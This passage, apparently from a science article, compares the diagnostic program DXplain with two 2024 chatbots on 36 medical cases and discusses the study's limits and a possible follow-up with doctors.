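The differences could be due to chance, and the study's team works at the laboratory that develops DXplain. Newer chatbots would probably do better. Still, the old program was at least as accurate as two leading chatbots of 2024, so better diagnoses can't explain why the chatbots are so much more popular. The effort they save is a more likely reason. Three physicians read each case and marked the findings, and two members of the team then translated these into DXplain's vocabulary. With the chatbots, the team could paste in the text.

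The systems also made different mistakes. DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in more than half of the cases that each chatbot missed, and each chatbot listed it in four of the nine cases that DXplain missed. A doctor who consulted DXplain and one of the chatbots would see the correct diagnosis more often, but would have up to 50 suggestions to sort through.

No doctor made a decision in this comparison, so it measures the quality of the advice and not its influence on doctors. An earlier study used the same 36 cases to test two older diagnostic programs with medical students, residents and experienced doctors. The participants' lists of diagnoses improved after they consulted a program, and the medical students' lists improved most. Researchers could repeat that study, randomly assign doctors to DXplain or a current chatbot, and record each doctor's diagnosis before and after the advice.
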